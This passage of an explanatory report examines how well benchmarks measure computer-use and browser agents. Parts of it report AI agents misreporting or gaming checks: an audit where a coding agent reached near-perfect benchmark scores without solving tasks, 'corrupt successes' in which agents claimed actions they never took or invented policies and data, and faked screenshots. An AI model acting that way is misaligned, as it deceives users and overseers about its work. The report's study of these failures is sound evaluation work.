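| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60.6% | 64.7% | 0.8% | 56.6 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 49.0% | 54.8% | 0.4% | 38.9 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 46.0% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 42.9 |

The enlarged images give the clearest evidence of a routine. The target was still visible but had moved, yet OS-Genesis-8B clicked the old position, and the related OS-Genesis-7B did much the same. The other nine models almost always moved their click, so they were using the picture, but they still lost between 36.5 and 62 points.

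The results for covered and erased targets are harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues treat a click on the target's old location as a sign of memory, but the model also had a step instruction, such as one to press a particular button, and could see from the rest of the screen where that button should be. A person given the same instruction might well click on the black block too, but the study didn't test this. A static screenshot also can't show the agent that its click did nothing. The models could instead go back, go to the home screen, wait or end the task. AgentCPM-GUI-8B chose these options most often, but in only 18% of cases with a covered target and 13% with an erased one.

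In a further test, a UI-TARS model got 15.1% of steps right without a screenshot or a step instruction. A random click would succeed about 6% of the time, because the scoring accepts any click within 14% of the screen's size. With the screenshot restored but the target covered, the model got 53.8% right. Some of its success therefore came from a routine it could follow without seeing the page, but much more came from what was still visible on the screen.

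The researchers also replaced the step instruction with "Click the Amazon APP" on steps where the model had to type text or open an app. GUI-Owl's success rate fell by 97.7 points, while Aguvis's fell by only 6.6, so Aguvis mostly ignored the false instruction. This looks like scripted behaviour, but Aguvis must have had other information about the task to know what to type, and ignoring an instruction that contradicted that information may have been sensible.

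GUI-Owl's reasoning was inconsistent in one pair of examples. It tapped the target's position when a black block covered the target, but explored the screen when the target was gone. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to mechanical reasoning, in which the model recalls a stored action. A simpler explanation is that a black block, unlike an empty space, suggests a hidden button.

### Habits that training creates

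Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs based on different eras of the web. An early design might have the search box at the bottom of the page, while a modern one might have a search icon and pop-up ads. The content and the 231 goals were the same in every design, and people achieved 97.1% of the goals in each.

The researchers then trained copies of a small open model, Qwen-3 4B, to imitate another agent's successful runs. Each copy received a text outline of the page.

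| Designs used in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training the model on design 1 alone reduced its success on design 5 from 18.8% to 9.7%. The model had apparently learned steps that suited design 1 but worked less well on design 5 than its original behaviour. The difficulty of design 5 can't explain the drop, because the page was the same before and after training. Training on design 5 also reduced success on design 1, from 22.0% to 13.6%.

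Training on five designs raised success on the unseen sixth to 29.7%. Variety probably helped, but this copy of the model also trained on about five times as many examples, and Ishmam and Marino found elsewhere that more examples improved the results of their training method. They didn't separate the two effects in this comparison.

Scores also depend on how the model receives the page. Without extra training, the larger Qwen-3 VL 8B scored between 20.4% and 27.8% across the six designs when it read the HTML, but between 2.6% and 21.4% when it worked from screenshots with numbered marks. A redesign usually changes a page's appearance more than its text, so the second range may reflect poor vision as much as habit. All these models are also very weak by current standards. The best score without extra training was 29.2%, and the study includes no frontier model.

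### When a click stops working

*StressWeb*, from April 2026, disrupts websites in ways that change how an agent has to act. It runs each of its 149 tasks, on ten sites, once on the normal site and once under each of six disturbances. A program checks several milestones per task, and the table shows the share that agents reached.

| Condition | Average of eight models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
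|---|---|---|---|
| Normal site | 53.9% | 55.0% | 55.5% |
| Redundant and hidden page code | 49.8% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| Some clicks and typing fail at random | 46.1% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| Distorted layout | 45.8% | 41.6% | 49.1% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31.3% | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Double click needed, no notice | 26.2% | 28.9% | 23.4% |

The double-click conditions come closest to testing whether agents follow a habit. A single click selects the item but doesn't open it, so an agent that checks the result has a reason to try something else. Without the notice, people reached every milestone and needed 7.7 steps on average, compared with 7.0 on the normal site. GPT-5.2 went from about 66 steps to 96, close to the limit of 100. In many of the long runs, agents kept repeating an action that no longer worked.

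The notice raised Opus 4.5's score by ten points, so part of its difficulty was discovering the new rule. Even with the rule written on the page, Opus 4.5 scored 16 points below its normal level. The notice made almost no difference to the score of GLM-4.6V, the weakest model under these conditions.

These drops probably overstate how much of an agent's behaviour is scripted. An agent that never discovers it has to double-click can miss every later milestone in the task because of one habit. The agents also struggled on the normal sites, taking 49 to 80 steps for tasks that took people seven.

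*RealGUINoise* (2026) added interface noise to desktop and web tasks and gave agents three attempts at each. The share of tasks they solved at least once fell by between 13.8% and 42.9% of its original value, and agents with identical scores under normal conditions had very different scores with the noise.

### A harder page or a broken habit?

The best comparison with people comes from Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), who built 519 pairs of tasks on seven websites for *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. Both tasks in a pair have the same instruction and the same check of the site's stored data, but one adds an obstacle that a competent user could work around, such as a decoy record, a click that has no effect or a temporary error.

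The success rates of six agents fell by 17.9 to 27.6 percentage points, or 22.9 on average. The strongest agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. The published rates imply that it failed about 156 tasks it had solved on the normal site and solved only about 13 it had failed there. If the drop were due to chance alone, these two numbers would be similar.

People attempted 140 of the tasks, and their success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4%, so the changes made the tasks harder for them too. On an immediate second attempt, the drop was only 5.7 points. The first attempt is the fairer comparison, because the agents carried no memory from one run to the next, and it shows agents losing a little over twice as much as people. Yin and colleagues emphasise the second attempt and conclude that agents lose three to five times as much.

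Not all of the remaining gap comes from following a routine. In about one run in six, the site returned a false message of success without storing anything. Even an agent that read the message carefully would find the problem only by going back to the record. In one such run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and finished without checking the order. Agents failed 70% of the runs with false messages, close to their failure rate of about 67% across all the disrupted runs, so the false messages can't account for most of the drop.

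An agent may also fail on an unfamiliar control because the harness doesn't give it enough information, not because it ignores the information it has. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) built 60 interface components in plain HTML and in eight popular design libraries, with the same tasks for each. One model completed 91% of the tasks in plain HTML and 68% in the worst library. Many failures came from choices that appeared only after a click or from controls whose current state was missing from the page's structure. In a separate series of repairs, correcting the labels and roles of controls raised success from 43% to 67%, and exposing the choices and current state raised it to 90%.

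Gao also found evidence that agents don't depend heavily on familiar designs. When the underlying structure stayed the same, agents working from pixels completed 92% of tasks across 16 visual themes, compared with 94% for standard controls. Agents working from page structure completed 99.5% in both cases, but this is weak evidence because a new colour scheme barely changes what they receive. The study ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra at low reasoning settings. These models are newer than those in most of these tests, but the study's tasks were short.

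To find out which changes cause trouble, a test should vary one control at a time. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible with 65 original tasks and 87 variants. In 70 of the variants, exactly one control changes form, such as a pop-up calendar replaced by a date field, and another 12 change only the colour theme. The instruction and the conditions for success stay the same. The tasks run on six mock sites with no brand names and neutral addresses, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memories of a particular shop.

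The researchers define an agent's sensitivity to a control as its success rate on the original tasks minus its rate on the matching variants. But they published only combined scores for all 152 tasks, so the results don't show whether replacing a calendar affects any of the agents. They also don't show how much familiarity helps, because there is no branded version of the sites for comparison.

The combined scores show that a fair test has to keep the harness fixed. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 82.2% of the tasks in one harness and 57.2% in another. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores ranged from 59.2% to 79.6%, and its lowest came in the harness where Gemini scored highest.

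### Saved procedures that no longer fit

A saved procedure that doesn't fit the task doesn't necessarily cause a mistake. Cao gave a small open model, Qwen3 8B, a procedure for finding the cheapest products in a shop, then gave it tasks that the procedure didn't fit. In one, the shopper wanted four packs of almonds and three of rice crackers. The procedure was to add up the lowest prices, with no mention of quantities, which would have given a total of $5. The model found the correct total, $17. In another task, the two cheapest products cost $8 together, but a discount brought a different pair down to $7, and the model chose that pair.

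None of the errors that Cao had predicted appeared in 32 runs, but at most 18 of those runs tested the prediction, because eight had no saved procedure and in six others the procedure suited the task. If the error rate were 15%, 18 independent runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no errors. The model also received everything it needed in one short text prompt and never used a browser. On a real site, the discount might be on a page that the saved procedure never opens.

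An earlier pilot did produce a suspicious result. With either of two saved procedures, the model paid $36.80 for products that it bought for $20.00 without one. The cheaper run suggests that the task itself was not too difficult for the model. One of the procedures explicitly told it to allow for quantities, so forgetting them doesn't explain the mistake. Eighteen further runs did not reproduce the mistake consistently, and its cause is unknown.

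### What would count as reading the page

People use routines too. In Yin and colleagues' study, people took about half as long on their second attempt at a disrupted site, and their success rate rose from 66.4% to 75.0%, because they had already learned how to get round the problem. In *StressWeb*, people probably began with an ordinary single click as well, but they adapted with less than one extra step on average.

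A competent agent can therefore start with a familiar sequence, as long as it checks the result and changes its approach when the sequence no longer fits. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, an agent that had to play a video stream in VLC followed the correct steps to the right dialog, but it clicked beside "Play" instead of on it and assumed it had finished without checking the result.

For the dental appointment, convincing evidence would come from repeated runs on several versions of the form:

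- On the original form, a state check would confirm how often the agent succeeds.
- With the button moved or renamed, or "Confirm" and "Cancel" swapped, that rate would stay the same apart from chance.
- With the 14th taken, or the consent box replaced by one for marketing, the agent would do the right new thing before it sent the terminal request.

People should complete the same versions, so that the tester can tell how much harder each one is. The changes should be ones the model hasn't practised in training. Reliably detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 independent runs on each version.

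The studies described here don't provide this evidence for the best models of late 2026. The strongest models in the paired tests are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made almost no mistakes in the office test, but Word, Excel and PowerPoint are among the most familiar programs in the world. The models had to read the instructions and files to enter the right values, but they could have operated the menus largely by routine.

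## Can an agent pass a test without doing the task?

An agent can pass a test without doing the task, or without using the skill the test is meant to measure, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a chapter but stopped after reading the file and wrote nothing. The harness gave the submission a perfect score, even though the harness's own validity check marked it invalid.

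Undeserved passes come about in at least four ways, and a different comparison exposes each of them:

| How the agent passes | Example | Comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| It already knows the answer | It gives a clinic's address from memory | The same model without web access |
| The check accepts too little | It sends an empty reply to an impossible request | An agent that does nothing |
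| The task doesn't need the skill | It edits a spreadsheet with a script instead of the menus | An agent that can type commands but can't see the screen |
| The result is right but the procedure was wrong | It cancels a booking without asking for the required confirmation | The same runs, counting only those that broke no rule |

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two properties that a sound test needs. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill in question. *Outcome validity* means that the check passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Remembered answers and scripts are problems of task validity, because the agent completed the task without using that skill. A perfect score for a missing summary is a problem of outcome validity. A run that violates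 the procedure could be either kind of problem or neither, depending on whether the rules are part of the task.

### Answers the model already knew

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that should take long browsing across several sites to answer. In one, the agent must identify a school from clues such as a three-day event the school held in 2002. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the social media company Xiaohongshu gave models the questions without search tools.

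MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open model, scored 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, so it kept about 61% of its score without them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them, keeping about 29%. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax solved 44.5% of the tasks from memory, but that figure counts every task it got right at least once in four attempts. A user who asked only once would get fewer right answers.

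The researchers then had six models search a fixed library of documents. They had removed everything that supported the right answers but left in irrelevant and misleading documents. Every model did worse than it had with no tools. MiniMax's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and the average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. The drop only partly fits that explanation, because an agent that relied on its memory could have kept its answer when the search found no support, but most of the correct answers disappeared. An accuracy score doesn't show whether a misleading document led the model to change its answer, which would be a fault, or the model declined to give an answer it couldn't support, which may be reasonable caution.

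The researchers also found that in more than half of the search queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. This is weaker evidence of a problem than it sounds, since people also research by guessing a name and looking it up. A clearer weakness is that after a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the four models in this comparison used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

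To reduce the advantage of memory, the researchers had people write 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, GPT-5.4 did best at 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp. MiniMax, which had the best memory for BrowseComp answers, came last with 28.0%. According to the scores in the paper, the eleven models fell by 14 to 36 points, although the abstract reports 25 to 40. People solved about 30% of each set, so the new questions are probably not much harder in themselves.

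These agents had a search tool, a page reader and a place to run code, but no browser to click in, so the study is evidence about read-only tasks. Memory helps much less with state-changing tasks such as booking a clinic appointment, because the agent has to add the appointment to the clinic's database.

A user who wants a fact may not mind whether the agent looked it up. Answering from memory is quick, takes little computation, and is usually good enough for a fact like the year a bridge opened. But a fare or a clinic's opening hours may have changed since the model was trained, and an answer from memory gives the user no page to check. For a fair comparison, an agent tested without web access should also get the same number of attempts per question as in the normal test.

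### Checks that accept too little

Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned only empty replies on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service test tau2-bench. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while a GPT-4o agent passed 35%. 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct result for those tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

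It would be wrong to subtract 38 points from every agent's score, because an agent that looks up the fare rules and refuses has earned its pass. But the overall score then says little about the tasks that require an action. If an agent passes a share $s$ of all tasks and the do-nothing agent passes a share $b$, the agent's success rate $r$ on the remaining tasks can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max\left(0,\frac{s-b}{1-b}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1,\frac{s}{1-b}\right).$$

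For an agent that scores 60% on the airline tasks, that range runs from 35% to 97%. Researchers can remove the uncertainty by reporting scores for the two groups of tasks separately. The same formula works for answers a model remembers. MiniMax's scores with and without tools imply that search let it answer at least 51% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory.

WebArena had a smaller problem of this kind. Its LLM judge accepted empty replies on some impossible tasks, and its text matching passed replies that mixed the answer with irrelevant material. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. On a smaller set of tasks, Gan and colleagues later found that WebArena's checker also failed to count real successes by GPT-5.5. These missed successes were worth more points than the earlier faults had added, so the two errors can't simply cancel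 out. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's score in that part of the test by 28 points.

These findings come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues compiled and applied to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. The checklist's guidelines for developers include keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, testing for unwanted changes as well as required ones, and publishing the scores of trivial agents for comparison.

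The problem persisted in a 2026 audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent look for weaknesses in ten benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld. The agent reached nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. After up to three rounds of repairs to the benchmarks, the agent could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld, though another attacker might still find a way.

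An audit like this shows how an agent could pass without doing the task, but ordinary agents may never try. *Agentic Reward Modeling*, for instance, reports that OSWorld-Verified's scripts passed no run wrongly. A checker that is easy to fool can therefore still pass only runs that completed the task, when agents aren't trying to fool it.

Other tests show larger effects in ordinary runs. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 114 desktop tasks that combine work on the screen with typed commands. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% when the grading covered only the final results, but 33.3% when an LLM judge also examined the screenshots, logs and actions, so it lost 23 of its 61 passes. The instructions let agents honestly skip a part they couldn't do, and the judge gives no credit to runs with fake screenshots or made-up measurements. But the judge also scores other things, such as efficiency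 and correct use of tools, so some of the 23 lost passes may not have involved faking.

Users gain little when a check passes an agent that has done too little. The one partial exception is an impossible request, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, where the agent is right to leave the booking alone. Even then, it should tell the customer that the change isn't possible, and a check of the database alone doesn't test for that.

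### Tasks that don't need the screen

Developers often cite OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, as evidence that a model can operate a computer by sight. Each of its 361 tasks runs on a virtual Linux machine and is graded only on the machine's final state. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the tasks when the best scores were just under 70%. It estimated that an agent could complete about 15% of them using only commands typed in a terminal, and that in another 30% it could replace much of the intended clicking with typed commands and Python scripts.

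One task in the second group is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can find out which file is open and edit it with a few lines of code. OSWorld gives the same credit for either method. In some runs, models downloaded software for editing spreadsheets even though their harness had no tool for running code. Epoch AI did not count how often this happened.

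The percentages are based on human judgement. One author classified every task, the other reviewed a random sample, and the published figures use the classifications they agreed on. These figures may now be too low. Li and colleagues reran OSWorld with an agent that had only a command line and could not see the screen. It solved most of the tasks, about as many as an agent using the same model with screenshots, in about half the steps. That would be hard to explain if more than half of the tasks depended on the screen.

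Leading agents now freely mix typed commands with mouse and keyboard actions. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports that its agent scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified, second only to Claude Opus 4.8 among the models compared. Typed commands made up 40.7% of the agent's actions on that benchmark and 55.1% on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. This score is a fair measure of how well the agent gets things done on a Linux machine, but a poor predictor of how well it would do with only a mouse and keyboard.

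*OpenComputer* (2026) compared typed commands with use of the screen on 343 tasks that an agent could do either way, and the agents that used the screen passed more often. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 622 seconds per task through the screen, compared with 141 seconds with typed commands.

For someone who wants the blank cells filled, a correct script is a better way to do the job. Some test designers accept this. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* builds a common grader for 581 single-site tasks, so that agents using a browser and agents using a site's programming interface can receive credit on comparable terms.

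The difference matters when someone uses the score to predict performance where the shortcut isn't available. A dental clinic's booking page may offer no programming interface to outsiders, and a consumer agent confined to a browser tab has no terminal. A script can also bypass a warning that the program would have shown to a person. Artificial Analysis avoided most of this problem in its office test by giving the models only browser actions and running the version with code separately. The test's 98% score is therefore better evidence of skill with a screen than a similar score on OSWorld would be.

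Test designers can also choose tasks that need both typed commands and the screen. In *WeaveBench*, agents with only typed commands passed at most 3.5% of the tasks, and agents with only the screen passed at most 1.8%. The second figure understates what screen-based agents can do, because their screenshots filled the model's input before the task ended.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

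A *corrupt success* is a run that passes the check although the agent broke a required procedure or invented something on the way. The ClawBench run that passed with a made-up phone number is one example. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how common such runs are on τ-bench, whose agents call software tools instead of using a browser. They counted a pass as clean only if it also met six conditions:

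| Condition | A run breaks it if the agent |
|---|---|
| Policy compliance | does something the company's rules forbid |
| Policy faithfulness | tells the customer about a rule that doesn't exist or gets one wrong |
| Execution consistency | claims an action that it didn't take |
| Data faithfulness | reports a price, date or flight detail that isn't in the data |
| Intent adherence | ignores or misreads what the customer asked for |
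| Question fulfilment | leaves a direct question unanswered without explanation |

In their notation, $U$ is 1 if the run passes the ordinary check and 0 if it doesn't, and each condition $I_j$ is also 1 or 0. The stricter score is the product

$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times \dots \times I_6,$$

so a single violation turns a pass into a failure. Three models attempted each task four times:

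| Model | Retail, all passes | Retail, clean passes | Airline, all passes | Airline, clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the passes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the ordinary check but well below it on the stricter one. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks on all four attempts by the ordinary check, but only 24% cleanly.

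The models broke the conditions in different ways. Mistral often made up flight details or miscalculated refunds, while nearly four fifths of Kimi's violations in the airline domain involved breaking or misstating policy. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the customer confirmed it but never called the tool. These runs still passed if the final database was correct. Advani distinguishes such corrupt successes from false successes, which fail the state check.

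GPT-5 served as the judge of whether each run met the conditions. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that it had labelled corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. That is good evidence that the judge raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. Missed violations matter here because GPT-5 was also the model with the best results, and a judge might overlook mistakes that it tends to make itself.

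The word "corrupt" also covers both minor and serious offences, because the stricter score counts an unanswered question as much as a forbidden refund. Some violations may come from τ-bench's impossible tasks, where an agent can misstate the rules to the customer and still pass because it rightly changed nothing. In a few runs, the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed the request, leaving the agent no chance to act. All three models are old by late 2026, so the 27% to 78% range shouldn't be applied to Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

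Browser agents have the same problem, though the evidence comes from weaker systems. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) attached 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three business web applications. Some rules require the agent to ask before deleting a record, and others forbid it to invent data for a form or open certain pages. Three open agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. The rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Tasks with more rules may also be harder in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

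Breaking some rules matters little to the user. If an agent books the right appointment without asking for a confirmation that the user would have given anyway, the user has lost nothing. Other rules guard against cases that a particular run may not contain. An agent that skips an identity check does no visible harm while every caller is the real customer, and a state check will keep passing it until an impostor calls. An agent that invents a policy can do more damage than the database shows, for example when a customer gives up on a refund because the agent wrongly said that the ticket didn't qualify.

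## What makes failures rarer or easier to notice?

Some remedies make an agent succeed more often, while others only reveal its failures. The agent in the earlier example completes 80% of its tasks, and about 18% of its "done" messages are false. Raising its success rate to 90% would cut that share to about 9%. Getting it to report only 40% of its failures as done, instead of 87%, would also cut the share to about 9%, but the agent would still complete only 80% of its tasks.

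The clearest gains in success come from fixing the connection between the model and the page, and from telling the model which values a site accepts. Asking a person to approve the final step is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In one experiment, people approved about a quarter of the requests that broke their own rules, even with the best of the four approval screens tested.

### Checking each action

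*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that works from screenshots and checks the page after every action. The harness records a "fingerprint" of the page before and after each click, consisting of its address, title, number of elements, length of text, scroll position and active field. If the two fingerprints match, the harness tells the model that nothing changed and names the element under the click. After the agent fills in a field, the harness reads back the field's contents.

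Han entered the agent in a contest with 100 hidden tasks, each asking for a fact from a live website. Over four submissions, all running Claude Opus 4.6, its score rose from 31 to 57. The gain is too large to attribute to chance, but each submission combined several changes. About seven of the first ten points gained came from finishing more tasks before the time limit.

The biggest fix was made before the first submission. The model's provider was shrinking each screenshot, so the model gave coordinates for the smaller image, and every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance across and down the page. The version that corrected this solved 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8. On another ten tasks, a new way of entering text, which included the read-back, raised the number solved from two to four.

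Telling the model about failures did much less by itself. Han added "no detectable change" notes to ten tasks in which the agent kept repeating itself. The model acknowledged the notes in its reasoning but carried on as before and solved none of the tasks. The harness now enforces limits on some actions instead. Wrong feedback also led the model to abandon a correct action. An early version checked only the main page, so it reported no change after a click that had worked inside an embedded frame.

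Han also sorted the 100 public practice tasks by their best outcome in any run:

| Best outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 55 |
| Reference answer outdated or based on another definition | 13 |
| Site unreachable from Han's network | 16 |
| CAPTCHA, canvas-only page or similar obstacle | 6 |
| Agent couldn't handle a frame, chart or control | about 4 |
| Agent took a wrong path or decision | 3 |

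Of the roughly 42 tasks without a correct answer, 29 failed because of the test or the network, and only about seven clearly failed because of the agent. The table records the best result from many runs, so a single run would contain more of the agent's own mistakes. The tasks are also read-only, so the table can't show how often the same agent would lose a booking.

A fingerprint shows that something changed, but not whether it was the right thing. If the agent clicks the 15th instead of the 14th, the page still changes. A stricter method compares the result with a prediction. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained two small phone agents to predict the effect of each action and check that prediction at the next step. The training penalised a false report of success four times as heavily as a false report of failure. When an earlier action had done nothing, the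 larger agent chose a correct recovery step in 52.5% of cases, compared with 45.5% for UI-TARS. But all the failures in its training left the screen unchanged, so it never learned to spot a click that changed the wrong thing.

Stronger models may already check their work without being made to. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a desktop harness that returns a success mark and a new screenshot of the window after each input. When they removed these checks, Claude Opus 5 completed 47 of 49 tasks instead of all 49, and neither failure was due to a missing check. The model compensated by requesting more screenshots. In the image editor GIMP, it requested 195 instead of 61, which raised the estimated cost by 57%. For this model, the automatic checks mainly reduced the cost of checking, though each version ran only once.

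### Sites that reject bad values

An agent can check every field and still fail silently if the site accepts a value it can't interpret. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this in commercial interfaces that programs call directly. One of them searches for people by seniority and company size. A search for "vp" returned 28,417 results, while "vice_president" returned no results and no error. Writing the size range as "51-200" instead of "51,200" made the server ignore the size filter and return 160,884 people.

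The researchers sent 219 deliberately altered requests to services from 27 companies, covering 71 parameters (the fields of a request). They left out the requests that a server had interpreted correctly and divided the rest by how the company had published its limits:

| How the limit was published | Test cases | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| In a form that a program can check, such as a list of allowed values | 111 | 0 |
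| Only in a sentence for human readers | 61 | 44 (72%) |

A published limit helps only if something enforces it. All the requests went through an intermediary called Monid, which checks them against the published rules. Monid raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the company. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid.

Publishing the accepted values also prevented mistakes. Twelve models had to fill in a "department" parameter whose description gave only one example out of at least 17 accepted terms. In all 88 scored attempts, they chose a value that silently failed. When Li and colleagues put the full list into the machine-readable description, none of 89 attempts failed this way. Without the list, agents tried another value only 11 times in 94 runs that ended with an empty result, and they never found one that worked.

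For web forms, this suggests using a dropdown instead of a free-text box, setting the earliest and latest dates in the date field, and having the server repeat every check. The wording of error messages matters too. Monid's messages identified the faulty parameter and listed the legal values, which gives an agent something to correct, whereas the companies' own messages indicated only that the input was invalid. But the study tested programming interfaces, and on a web page the agent also has to notice the error message.

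Strict limits on input can't catch a valid value that is wrong for the user, and an incomplete list of options can lead a model to choose one. A car-search interface described its vehicle condition field as "used or new", although the field also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 cases and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. A clinic's dropdown with no option for new patients could mislead an agent in the same way.

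### Tools instead of clicks

An agent can avoid some clicking errors by calling a higher-level tool, such as a function that searches a shop in one step. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Microsoft Research and Pennsylvania State University, tested when such tools help. It ran five models in three harnesses, each with and without its tools. The table shows WebArena success rates for the strongest and weakest of the five models.

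| Harness | Who wrote the tools | GPT-5, without and with tools | GPT-5-nano, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Agent | People | 36.5%, 49.9% | 10.1%, 22.5% |
| WALT | GPT-5-mini | 52.9%, 50.9% | 24.4%, 28.6% |
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o | 39.2%, 37.4% | 11.0%, 13.1% |

Human-written tools, which connected the agent directly to the sites' APIs, raised the scores of all five models by 12 to 20 points. Model-written tools reliably helped only models that were clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. The rest of the harness also mattered, since GPT-5 did better in WALT with no tools than in Hybrid-Agent with the human-written ones.

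Tools also generally increased the number of tokens the agents used, unlike in the office test, where working through code was much cheaper than using the browser. Hybrid-Agent offered an average of 437 tools per site, and its agents took more steps with them because they had to search for the right one. Many of SkillWeaver's tools were so specialised that no agent called them.

A model using a tool can also see only the result, not the steps in between. Lou and colleagues rewrote SkillWeaver's tools as plain instructions that the agent could adapt or ignore. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the tools or with neither, while GPT-5-nano did better with the tools. The study measured success but not false reports of success. A booking tool that returns the clinic's reference number should make a failure easier to notice, but one that replays a series of clicks and returns "done"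 could make it harder.

### A receipt or the saved record

After submitting a form, an agent can look for a receipt or reopen the saved record. A receipt is very easy to check, and it is better evidence if it repeats details such as the date and type of appointment. But it may confirm only that the request arrived, or it may be false, like the success messages in Yin and colleagues' experiment. An emailed receipt doesn't depend on the page the agent just used, though a shop may send one before checking its stock.

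Re-reading the record means leaving the form and opening, say, the list of appointments in the patient's account. This is the closest most users can get to a state check. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), where agents repair software, those that retested a web application after their last edit succeeded in 45.8% of attempts, compared with 5.7% for those that didn't. The gap probably overstates the benefit of retesting, because an agent that was already stuck may never have reached a final test. Only seven web attempts lacked a final test, and the gap for games was only four points.

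Re-reading can also confirm a misunderstanding, because the agent checks the result against its own interpretation of the request. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to change a document's uppercase text to lowercase. It changed only the passages written entirely in capitals, then opened the saved file and found what it expected. However, the grader required every letter to be lowercase.

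### Asking the user first

Of these three checks, only approval before submission can stop a wrong order before the site receives it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people catch requests that break a user's rules at that point. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, a request that looks harmless. Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke a rule.

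| What the screen showed | Rule-breaking requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

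Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The added gain from the summary could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Outside an experiment, few requests break a rule, so people may pay less attention. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts. Of the 290 reports of file problems in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had switched off the prompts altogether.

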